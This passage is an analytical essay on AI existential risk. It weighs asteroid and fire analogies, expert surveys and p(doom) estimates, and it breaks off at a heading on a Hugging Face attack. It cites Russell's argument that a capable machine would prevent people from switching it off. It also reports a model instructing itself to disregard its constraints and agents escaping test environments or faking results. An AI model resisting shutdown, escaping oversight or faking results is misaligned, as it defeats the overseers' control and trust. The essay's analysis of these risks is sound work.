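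The fact that people build AI therefore supports both optimism and pessimism. They can choose not to build dangerous AI at all, an option they don't have with an asteroid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause extinction, yet its statement *The Problem* (2024) still holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. But people also invest in AI and work to make it arrive sooner, which nobody does with an asteroid.

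Tegmark seems to have noticed the difficulty, because in his last paragraph he instead describes humanity as racing towards a cliff, with time left to slow down or change course. This better describes how the danger arises, because people can avoid a cliff by stopping, whereas an asteroid would hit even if everyone did nothing. But the cliff comparison no longer supports his opening prediction that humanity would "shift into high gear", because people in a race want to win it, whereas everyone wants an asteroid to miss.

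### AI is valuable

They want to win because AI is useful. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which relies on a type of neural network that he pioneered. He credits the braking systems with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. Other people hope that more advanced systems will cure diseases or end poverty. A real asteroid has no such benefits, so nobody objects to deflecting it.

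Tegmark anticipates this point. His list includes "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", which he notes characters in the film also say. He agrees that superintelligence could help humanity flourish for billions of years, but only if it is aligned. Russell calls the appeal to benefits "precisely backwards". He argues that without the potential benefits nobody would be developing AI, so there would be no danger, and that if people don't deal with the danger there will be no benefits. He cites nuclear power, where the world added new capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before the Chernobyl accident, and Italy gave up nuclear power altogether.

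These replies work against someone who thinks that the benefits cancel the risk, but less well against someone who thinks that caution means giving up too many of those benefits. If astronomers launch a deflection mission and the asteroid would have missed anyway, the world has wasted the money it spent on the mission. If governments stop AI for good and it would have been safe, people lose whatever it would have given them, which might include treatments for diseases they will die of. Much of these benefits could also come from systems well short of superintelligence.

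How much people would give up by being cautious depends on what they stop. In 2023, Tegmark was defending a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then the most capable model. Such a pause would delay benefits by about six months and wouldn't affect existing systems such as emergency braking. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up far more, so its supporters need stronger evidence of danger. The asteroid comparison hides this difference, because any deflection large enough to make an asteroid miss Earth works equally well.

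Tegmark took the asteroid from a satirical film about climate change, but climate change itself is more like AI than an asteroid is. People cause it by doing things that benefit them, stopping has real downsides, and the harm builds up gradually.

### No single object and no single date

When astronomers discover an asteroid, they don't know at once whether it will hit Earth. Torbet (2026) reports in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* that the European Space Agency's asteroid centre starts with what one of its mathematicians calls a "cloud of possible orbits", all consistent with the measurements so far. Further observations rule some of them out. The best observations come from many places around the world, so the centre also contacts astronomers in what another member of the team calls "less friendly countries", and by the end everyone is discussing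 the same asteroid and the same date.

Elon Musk said that AI would hit people "like an asteroid" (Fortune, 2023), which suggests one impact on one day. Yann LeCun thinks that expecting such a sudden arrival is the central mistake of people who fear AI. Superintelligence is "not going to be an event", he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expects researchers first to build machines about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, then to improve them step by step and learn to make them behave along the way. He expects human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer.

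In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in all domains, but he disputes that this will happen quickly or suddenly.

If Good's argument is right, though, progress could be slow for decades and then very fast, and the last part would look much like an impact to anyone living through it. MIRI offers the game of Go as a precedent. Within about a year, programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

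Go may be a special case, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who has won. LeCun points out that computers can also check programs and mathematical proofs, but that for most other questions a person has to judge whether an answer is good. Progress might then be explosive in mathematics and programming but slow in fields such as medicine, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. Good would still have reason to worry, since programming is a large part of building AI. But his argument requires AI research as a whole to be this easy to check, and that research also involves long and expensive experiments.

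LeCun also objects that intelligence is a collection of many skills, so nobody can rank two different minds on a single scale. If so, there is no particular moment at which AI overtakes humanity. In reply to a similar argument, Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has not protected them, because their survival depends on what people decide. MIRI also expects AI to have a strange mixture of weak and superhuman skills for a while, so MIRI and LeCun agree that there is no clear arrival date, though they agree on very little else.

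Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have also changed. In 2015 Tegmark said that the systems people feared might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years. Ten years later, in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he put the range at two, five or ten years, depending on whom one asks. Astronomers would change an asteroid's predicted arrival date this much because they had measured its path better, whereas people change their AI forecasts by judging what new models can do. Their revisions may well be sensible, but people who read the same evidence differently can go on disagreeing for years because they have no equivalent of an orbital calculation to settle the question.

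### How to deflect an asteroid

The asteroid comparison also suggests that people know what to do. To turn a direct hit into a near miss, they have to shift the asteroid by at least one Earth radius, or about 6,400 kilometres. If they change its speed by an amount *v* at a time *t* before the impact, and the asteroid simply drifts in a straight line, it will have moved by *v* × *t* when it reaches Earth. The necessary change in speed is therefore

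v = 6,400 km / t

Ten years is about 315 million seconds, so the answer is 2 centimetres per second. With one year left, it is 20 centimetres per second.

| Time before impact | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.4 cm/s |
| 10 years | 2 cm/s |
| 1 year | 20 cm/s |
| 1 month | 240 cm/s |

The first and third rows correspond to Russell's example of an asteroid found in 2019 and due in 2069. A push in 2068 would have to be fifty times as strong as one in 2019. These figures ignore orbital effects. Changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long it takes to orbit the sun, so the shift usually builds up faster than the table shows.

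NASA tried the method in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). The target was a small, harmless asteroid that circled a larger one about every twelve hours. The crash shortened each circuit by about half an hour, which meant a change in speed of roughly 3 millimetres per second. At that speed an asteroid would take almost seventy years to drift one Earth radius, and the same crash would have changed a heavier asteroid's speed by less. Torbet writes that such a mission could deflect even a very large asteroid given enough time, but that could mean many decades. DART showed that the method works, but not that a spacecraft of that size could deflect a large asteroid at short notice.

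Nobody has a comparable method for superintelligence. Tegmark writes that researchers have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" for aligning or controlling one, and Russell thinks the field is built on a fixed objective, which he wants to replace. Even LeCun agreed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that large language models "are not controllable". He proposes a different kind of system that would choose its answers by optimising an objective that includes guardrails, such as obeying people unless this would hurt others. He says nobody will prove mathematically that such a system is safe, but engineers would correct the guardrails as they found mistakes, much as they spent decades making jet engines reliable.

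Persuasion is the main task in *Don't Look Up*, where the scientists know how to save the world and the politicians won't let them. Engineers don't know how to align a superintelligence, so even a government that accepted everything in Tegmark's article couldn't order them to do it. It could pay for research or stop companies from building a superintelligence. Tegmark's pause was meant to gain time for safety standards and plans.

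Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, as *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* points out ("SSSB" stands for "small solar system body"). A method for making a superintelligence obey would raise a similar problem, since somebody would have to decide whom it obeys.

### Does early work on AI help as much?

Starting early helps with an asteroid because a small push has more time to move it off course and engineers have more time to prepare. The first reason explains the pattern in the table above, but it has no obvious equivalent in AI. A safety technique doesn't become ten times as effective because someone invented it ten years before it was needed. Early research can lead to later research, but nobody knows at what rate, so the asteroid comparison doesn't show that each year's delay in AI safety work multiplies the effort needed by a known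 amount.

The second reason may carry over to AI, but engineers who deflect an asteroid know what they are deflecting, while people who work on AI safety don't know how a superintelligence will be designed. Some of them conclude that much early work will be wasted. LeCun's comparison with jet engines supports this view. Engineers made jet engines safe by improving real ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made turbine blades safer before turbines existed. LeCun also expects problems that researchers "have not encountered" yet. If he is right that language models won't lead to human-level AI, then someone who learns to control a language model may be studying the wrong kind of system. Tegmark inadvertently strengthens this argument when he calls it naive to assume that the fastest route from AGI to superintelligence is a larger language model, since an AGI could discover much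 better designs. That possibility is a reason to hurry, but it also makes it harder to know what to work on.

The opposite answer is that some work does not depend on the design. NASA doesn't know which asteroid will next threaten the Earth, or whether it will be solid rock or loose rubble, but DART could practise on a harmless one because a collision transfers momentum to any asteroid. Russell in effect makes an equally general claim about AI, that any machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off and no reason to protect anything the objective leaves out. Research on how to avoid this would be useful for many possible designs, including LeCun's proposal, which also optimises an objective. LeCun would reply that people can fix the objective when it goes wrong, and Russell would answer that a sufficiently capable machine would prevent them from doing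 so.

In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (Pogue, 2015), Tegmark makes a historical comparison that fits both answers. He said it would have been hard to explain the danger of nuclear weapons to anyone in 1925, because they were just an idea, and that AI was now at the same stage, "so we should think about it now". A physicist in 1925 could not have designed a safety catch for an atomic bomb, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. But diplomats with very little knowledge of physics could have thought about how rival countries might inspect each other's laboratories.

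The work worth doing early therefore depends on how much people already know about the design. If superintelligence is only a few years away, it will probably resemble current systems, and experiments on those systems are likely to be useful. If it is several decades away, as LeCun's view allows, general theory and international agreements are more useful than detailed engineering. Unlike pushing an asteroid, which always achieves more the earlier it is done, some work on AI achieves more if people wait until they know what they are building, though by then they may not have time to finish it.

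## Does a 10 percent chance mean the same for AI as for an asteroid?

In Tegmark's comparison, half of the experts see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, both from his imaginary asteroid and from advanced AI. Astronomers would get their figure by measuring the asteroid's orbit, whereas the figure for AI comes from a questionnaire.

### How astronomers calculate the odds

Astronomers' measurements fit a range of orbits, which put the asteroid in different places on the date when its path crosses Earth's. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of those orbits in which the asteroid hits Earth.

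Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across. Suppose the range is a thin strip that includes Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. If the strip is 1,000,000 kilometres long, the probability of impact is 12,700 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.3 percent. Further measurements shorten the strip.

| Length of the strip | Is Earth on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | yes | 1.3% |
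| 500,000 km | yes | 2.5% |
| 200,000 km | yes | 6.4% |
| 200,000 km | no | 0% |

The odds therefore climb as astronomers learn more, until either Earth turns out to lie outside the strip or an impact becomes certain. The climb isn't bad news in itself, because on average new measurements don't change the odds. Suppose they are about to cut the strip from 1,000,000 kilometres to 200,000. Earth has about a one in five chance of still being on the strip, in which case the odds of impact rise to 6.4 percent. Otherwise they fall to zero. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is about 1.3 percent, the same as before the measurements.

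In a real calculation, positions near the middle of the range are more likely than positions near its ends. So the odds of an impact can fall while Earth is still inside the range, if better measurements move the middle away from Earth.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1 percent. That was the highest figure the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The previous record was 2.7 percent, for Apophis in 2004, according to FOX 29's *Earth is in the clear*. If the asteroid's possible positions had been spread evenly along a strip, Earth would have covered 3.1 percent of it, and the strip would have been about 410,000 kilometres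 long, a little more than the distance to the Moon.

After one more night of observations, NASA cut its estimate of the chance of impact to 1.5 percent. By 23 February it was 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000. In its final notice on the asteroid (IAWN, 2025), the International Asteroid Warning Network ruled out any significant chance of an impact in the next century. FOX Weather's *Earth in the clear from Asteroid 2024 YR4 strike in 2032* reports a later estimate of 1 in 59,000. Astronomers expect the asteroid to pass about 269,000 kilometres away, or 21 times Earth's diameter.

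Asteroid 2024 YR4 was always on a path that would miss Earth in 2032, but the 3.1 percent estimate was reasonable given what astronomers knew on 18 February. It was the probability of an impact, not of human extinction. Newspapers called the asteroid a "city-killer", and even a certain impact would not have threatened humanity.

NASA and the European Space Agency both calculate the odds of asteroid impacts, and astronomers share their measurements. If half of them put the chance of an impact at 10 percent or more and the other half put it lower, they would look for a mistake in the calculations. Tegmark's asteroid comparison is odd because its astronomers disagree the way AI researchers do.

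### What AI Impacts asked

Tegmark's figure for AI comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 replies, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent.

AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent. AI Impacts also asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5 percent. Others answered a narrower version, in which the cause was "human inability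 to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 percent.

So "half gave at least 10 percent" is true only of the narrower version. It is nearly true of the question with five outcomes, where 48 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, though 25 percent gave it no chance. On the general question, the median was 5 percent, so at most half answered 10 percent or more. None of the questions was about extinction alone, since "disempowerment" also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

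The answers to the last two questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts suggests that the inconsistency may be due to chance, because different people answered each version, or that the more specific story may have seemed more believable.

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey twice. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. It ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10 percent), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 percentages in the last column of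 the table come from the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), as quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

| Year of answers | Question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | half at most |
| 2022 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% | half at least |
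| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, three wordings | 5%, 5% and 10% | 41% to 51% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, three wordings combined | 10% | 51% |

By the end of 2024, then, Tegmark's "half" had become accurate. On the general question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People like round numbers and probably seldom answer 7 percent, so a small change in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

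Researchers' answers vary widely. In 2024 a quarter answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. Researchers also disagree about what to do. Portfolio reports that 34 percent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it does now, 34 percent if it developed more slowly, and 29 percent if the pace stayed the same.

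### Who answered, and how much they knew

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the respondents would be more worried than researchers in general.

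Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks this effect is small. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95 percent of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

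Some of these people couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, yet their numbers were only somewhat lower than those of people who had thought about it a great deal. This is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the figure, but it is also a reason to trust the figure less, because an amateur's guess at an asteroid's orbit would not usually agree with NASA's.

The way a question is asked can change the answer. Grace describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace says that researchers have seen this only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody knows which answers are more reliable. Answers can also depend on who is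 asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people at an event at Harvard, and their median answer before it began was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably already worried.

A person's *p(doom)* is their best guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios lists several, including 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, has said 10 to 20 percent, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", while repeating that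 nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Hinton's estimate has a time limit, and so does the one from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who said publicly that month that the chance was more than 10 percent within ten years. The general question from AI Impacts has no time limit. A 10 percent chance is about 1 percent a year if it covers a decade, but about 0.1 percent a year if it covers a century. Astronomers avoid this ambiguity because an impact probability always refers to particular dates.

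### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, calculating from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

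Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. People have proposed reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases, for AI too, such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

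Asteroids are an example of a risk that people can calculate. Astronomers have never observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones, from which they can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation a human brain performs and assumed that an AGI would need about as much. Even if they are right, their estimates only help predict when AGI might arrive and don't show whether people could control it.

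Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, spent months trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to be visible on a chart of the results.

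Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the superforecasters' good records on ordinary events don't show that they are good at judging very unlikely ones. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If both predicted a broad mixture of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second was worse, using a common scoring method. That number depends on the mixture. If a thousand events each had a one in a million chance, the second forecaster would expect about ten of them to happen, and the mistake would be obvious when none did. Forecasts of AI risk can't be tested this way, because there aren't a thousand comparable cases of a technology that might end humanity.

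Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe that AI will change the world, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they mention reasons the estimates might instead be too low, but set them aside. They consider this fair because high estimates are used to argue for restrictions, and in a democracy whoever wants a restriction has to justify it. Someone can accept this principle about government without believing that the risk is low.

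### Can anyone do without a guess?

Grace replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government is betting on how dangerous a technology is whether it regulates it or leaves it alone, even if nobody writes down a number. She doesn't claim the survey answers are accurate, but she thinks they show that many AI researchers are worried, which people used to deny, and that the danger deserves proper investigation.

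Writing the number down also lets other people check it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they show who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores or economic effects. The two sides disagree about whether skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction, and no one has a way to test this.

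Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on policy. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. His objection is fair, because their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk also lacks a reference class or a tested model.

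An asteroid's impact probability leaves out anything people might do to prevent the impact. The 3.1 percent for 2024 YR4 was the chance of an impact if nobody deflected it. AI poses a risk only if people build it, so any estimate of that risk has to assume something about how people will behave. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction if governments do nothing, and no chance if they act, and is 90 percent sure that they will act. This forecaster's p(doom) is 2 percent. If governments then did nothing because 2 percent seemed low, the forecaster would put the risk at 20 percent.

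### When the exact number matters

Some decisions come out the same whether the probability is high or low. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without some precaution, *r* the fraction of that risk that the precaution removes, *V* the value of what people would lose, and *C* the cost. The expected net benefit is

p × r × V − C

The table shows the net benefit of precautions at three costs, assuming that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, that a life is worth 1 million dollars (American regulators use a much higher figure), and that each precaution removes a tenth of the risk. The figures exclude future generations.

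| Probability | Expected lives saved | Cost $100 billion | Cost $5 trillion | Cost $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 830,000 | +$0.7 trillion | −$4.2 trillion | −$49.2 trillion |
| 1% | 8.3 million | +$8.2 trillion | +$3.3 trillion | −$41.7 trillion |
| 10% | 83 million | +$82.9 trillion | +$78 trillion | +$33 trillion |

The cheapest precaution, which might be a very large research programme, is worth its cost in every row, so people whose estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold could all support it. The most expensive, at several months of the world's economic output, is worth its cost only if the probability is above about 6 percent. One of Hanania's readers wrote that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. On these assumptions, the reader is right about the precautions in the first two cost columns but wrong about the one in the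 third.

The result depends just as much on *r*, which the AI Impacts questions about extinction don't cover. If the research programme removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, it would no longer be worth 100 billion dollars at a probability of 1 percent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, *r* is negative for restrictions, and a higher p(doom) would strengthen the case against them.

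If the table included the trillions of future lives that extinction might prevent, even a tiny probability of extinction would justify almost any measure to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward, however unlikely, might be infinite. They recommend choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. This is stricter than the test used in the table, and the research programme would pass it only if it had other benefits, such as making ordinary software more secure.

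### More evidence has not brought agreement

Astronomers ruled out an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 about two months after discovering it. Estimates of AI risk have not converged in this way. The organisers of the 2022 tournament reported that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. In 2026, the Swedish news service Omni described a newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low, and others said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

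Language models agree with one another more closely than human researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers in 2023. But 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks it unlikely that the answers are independent judgments. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between observatories that have each tracked an asteroid, because the models may have learned from the same survey.

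Astronomers' estimates converge because they all use the same laws of motion to work out which orbits a new position rules out. AI researchers have plenty of new observations, but only of current systems. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but the people who are worried have later systems in mind.

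Researchers can also read the same event in opposite ways without changing their estimates much. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to Scripps News. Researchers who expect people to lose control of AI will see an early example of that, while those who expect engineers to correct faults as they appear will see a fault that engineers found before release.

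People unsure about the asteroid 2024 YR4 in February 2025 had time to wait, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and further measurements were certain to narrow the range of possible paths. People who put off a decision about AI until the experts agree have no assurance that more time will bring agreement, and the systems in question may arrive before it does.

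## Can society learn to handle AI as it learned to handle fire?

Fire destroyed cities for thousands of years and now seldom does, because people learned from what went wrong. Some writers expect AI to become safer in the same way, while others think the history of fire shows why AI is different.

*No silver bullet*, a Roots of Progress essay on fire safety, gives a hopeful answer. It argues that AI safety will come about as fire safety did, "gradually, incrementally, through multiple layers of defense". Pumps, alarms, brick walls and exit doors each removed part of the danger in cities, and no single invention was enough. The essay criticises people who dismiss any safety measure that wouldn't stop the most powerful AI imaginable. It concedes that they have a reason, since some disasters may be too large to learn from, but recommends adopting every measure that helps at all.

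Tegmark draws a cautious lesson from fire in a passage of *Life 3.0* quoted in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. He writes that technologies have so far caused few enough accidents for their benefits to outweigh the harm. As they become more powerful, he expects a point at which "even a single accident could be devastating enough to outweigh all the benefits". He still accepts trial and error for some technologies. He notes that society invests more in the safety of nuclear reactors than in that of mousetraps, and he thinks AI belongs with the reactors. In his TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he called learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI. He wanted people to get these right the first time "because that might be the only time we'll get".

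Even so, he did not yet favour stopping AI. He told PRI (2017) that stopping technology was impossible, and that people should instead make sure their wisdom in managing it grows faster than its power.

His example of getting things right the first time was Apollo 11, the first Moon landing. NASA's engineers worked through everything that could go wrong before they put people on top of explosive fuel tanks. But NASA had also learned from mistakes. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, who couldn't open the capsule's inward-opening hatch in time. NASA redesigned the hatch and removed much of the flammable material before it sent anyone to the Moon. Apollo 11 succeeded at the first attempt partly because earlier failures had happened where the programme could survive them. For AI, then, a lot depends on whether people can make the important mistakes in tests.

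Hanson doubts that powerful technologies in general need more foresight. He calls nuclear power a bad example for Tegmark because excessive precaution has arguably killed it. Russell blames its decline on the Chernobyl accident. Both could be partly right, since accidents are one reason governments regulate.

### How cities stopped burning down

London burned in 1135, 1212 and 1666, and Boston burned four times between 1711 and 1872, according to The Roots of Progress. Most buildings were wooden and stood close together, and people used open flames for light, heat and cooking. Medieval towns made residents cover their fires at night.

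The London fire of 1666 is said to have started in a baker's shop. The next year, about a century before chemists worked out what burning is, Parliament required builders to use brick or stone for new houses in the City. London has had no accidental fire on that scale since. People can therefore learn from accidents without deeply understanding the danger, as long as they can see what makes it worse.

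Later disasters led to rules about getting people out. In 1903 about 600 people died at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, where some exits were locked or hard to find. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, many of them trapped behind a locked door. New York State set up a commission that could compel testimony and inspected well over a thousand workplaces. The state passed dozens of laws on its advice. Building codes came to require unlocked doors that open outwards and enough exits to empty the building.

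Even so, people repeated old mistakes. The owners of the Iroquois had advertised it as fireproof. A reader of The Roots of Progress points out that the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta was also advertised as fireproof before it burned in 1946, in the deadliest hotel fire in American history.

Some improvements came without a famous disaster. Electric light replaced open flames, but at first bad wiring caused more fires than the new lights prevented. Insurance companies, which had to pay for the damage, founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. They could do this because they saw many similar small fires.

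### Fewer fires or better firefighting?

Fire brigades and fire prevention achieved different things. In the nineteenth century, cities replaced rowdy volunteers with professional crews and gave them steam pumps, hydrants and the telegraph. By the early 1900s, these changes and safer construction had largely stopped fires from spreading across whole districts. People inside the building where a fire started could still die before the crew arrived.

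More recent estimates from the National Fire Protection Association, an American safety organisation, suggest that most of the progress since then has come from prevention. The estimates cover home fires reported to a fire department.

| Year | Home fires | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 734,000 | 5,200 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 338,000 | 2,840 | 8.4 |

Fire deaths fell by almost half between 1980 and 2021, even though the population grew by almost half. But a reported fire was slightly more likely to kill someone in 2021 than in 1980, so deaths fell only because there were fewer reported fires. Reported fires became less common partly because fewer people smoked and appliances became safer.

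These figures understate how much alarms and firefighters help. If a smoke alarm wakes someone who then puts out a small fire, the fire may go unreported, which makes the fires in the statistics worse on average. Fire departments were also already good in 1980, and without them the deaths per fire would presumably be much higher.

Tegmark could cite these figures to argue for prevention, but people wrote many fire-prevention rules after studying earlier fires. The figures therefore don't show that people could have written those rules without the fires.

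### When people can learn from accidents

Society can learn from accidents only if it survives them, and no fire has ever destroyed every city at once. People who worry about superintelligence think that losing control of it could be permanent, in which case society would have no chance to apply what it learned from the first serious accident.

Learning is also easier with many similar cases. A burning house in Boston resembles one in London, and wood burns today as it did in 1666. AI developers have plenty of failures to study, but the models change every few months, and a fix for one model may not work on its successor.

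Society can learn from a disaster only if investigators can find the cause and people have enough time to act on it before the next one. London had centuries to learn to handle fire. Another reader of The Roots of Progress agrees that safety comes in layers but worries that AI may not allow enough time, because its effects can be global at once, while earlier technologies at first caused harm slowly and locally.

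The first condition matters most, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Let *q* be the share of failures that are unrecoverable. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of surviving *n* failures is

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Unrecoverable share (q) | 10 failures | 100 failures | 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

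Even if society can recover from 99 out of 100 failures of a technology, learning by failing can still be too dangerous. The risk depends roughly on the chance that any one failure is unrecoverable (*q*) multiplied by the number of failures (*n*). For a 90 percent chance of survival, this product must stay below about 0.1.

The chance that people don't survive a given failure, *q*, would change over time. Suppose it starts at 1 percent. If people learn enough from every ten failures to halve *q*, they have an 82 percent chance of surviving the first fifty. If *q* stays at 1 percent, the chance is 61 percent. If AI becomes more capable so quickly that *q* doubles after every ten failures, the chance is 4 percent. Tegmark's race between power and wisdom is in effect about which of these three cases is closest to the truth.

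The record so far cannot settle the question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Humanity has survived all 44, but even if 6 percent of such failures were unrecoverable, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance of surviving that many, so the count alone doesn't rule out a rate that high. Better reasons to think that *q*, the chance that a failure is unrecoverable, is very small for today's agents include their dependence on computers that people can switch off, but those reasons may not apply to a superintelligence.

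### The attack on Hugging Face

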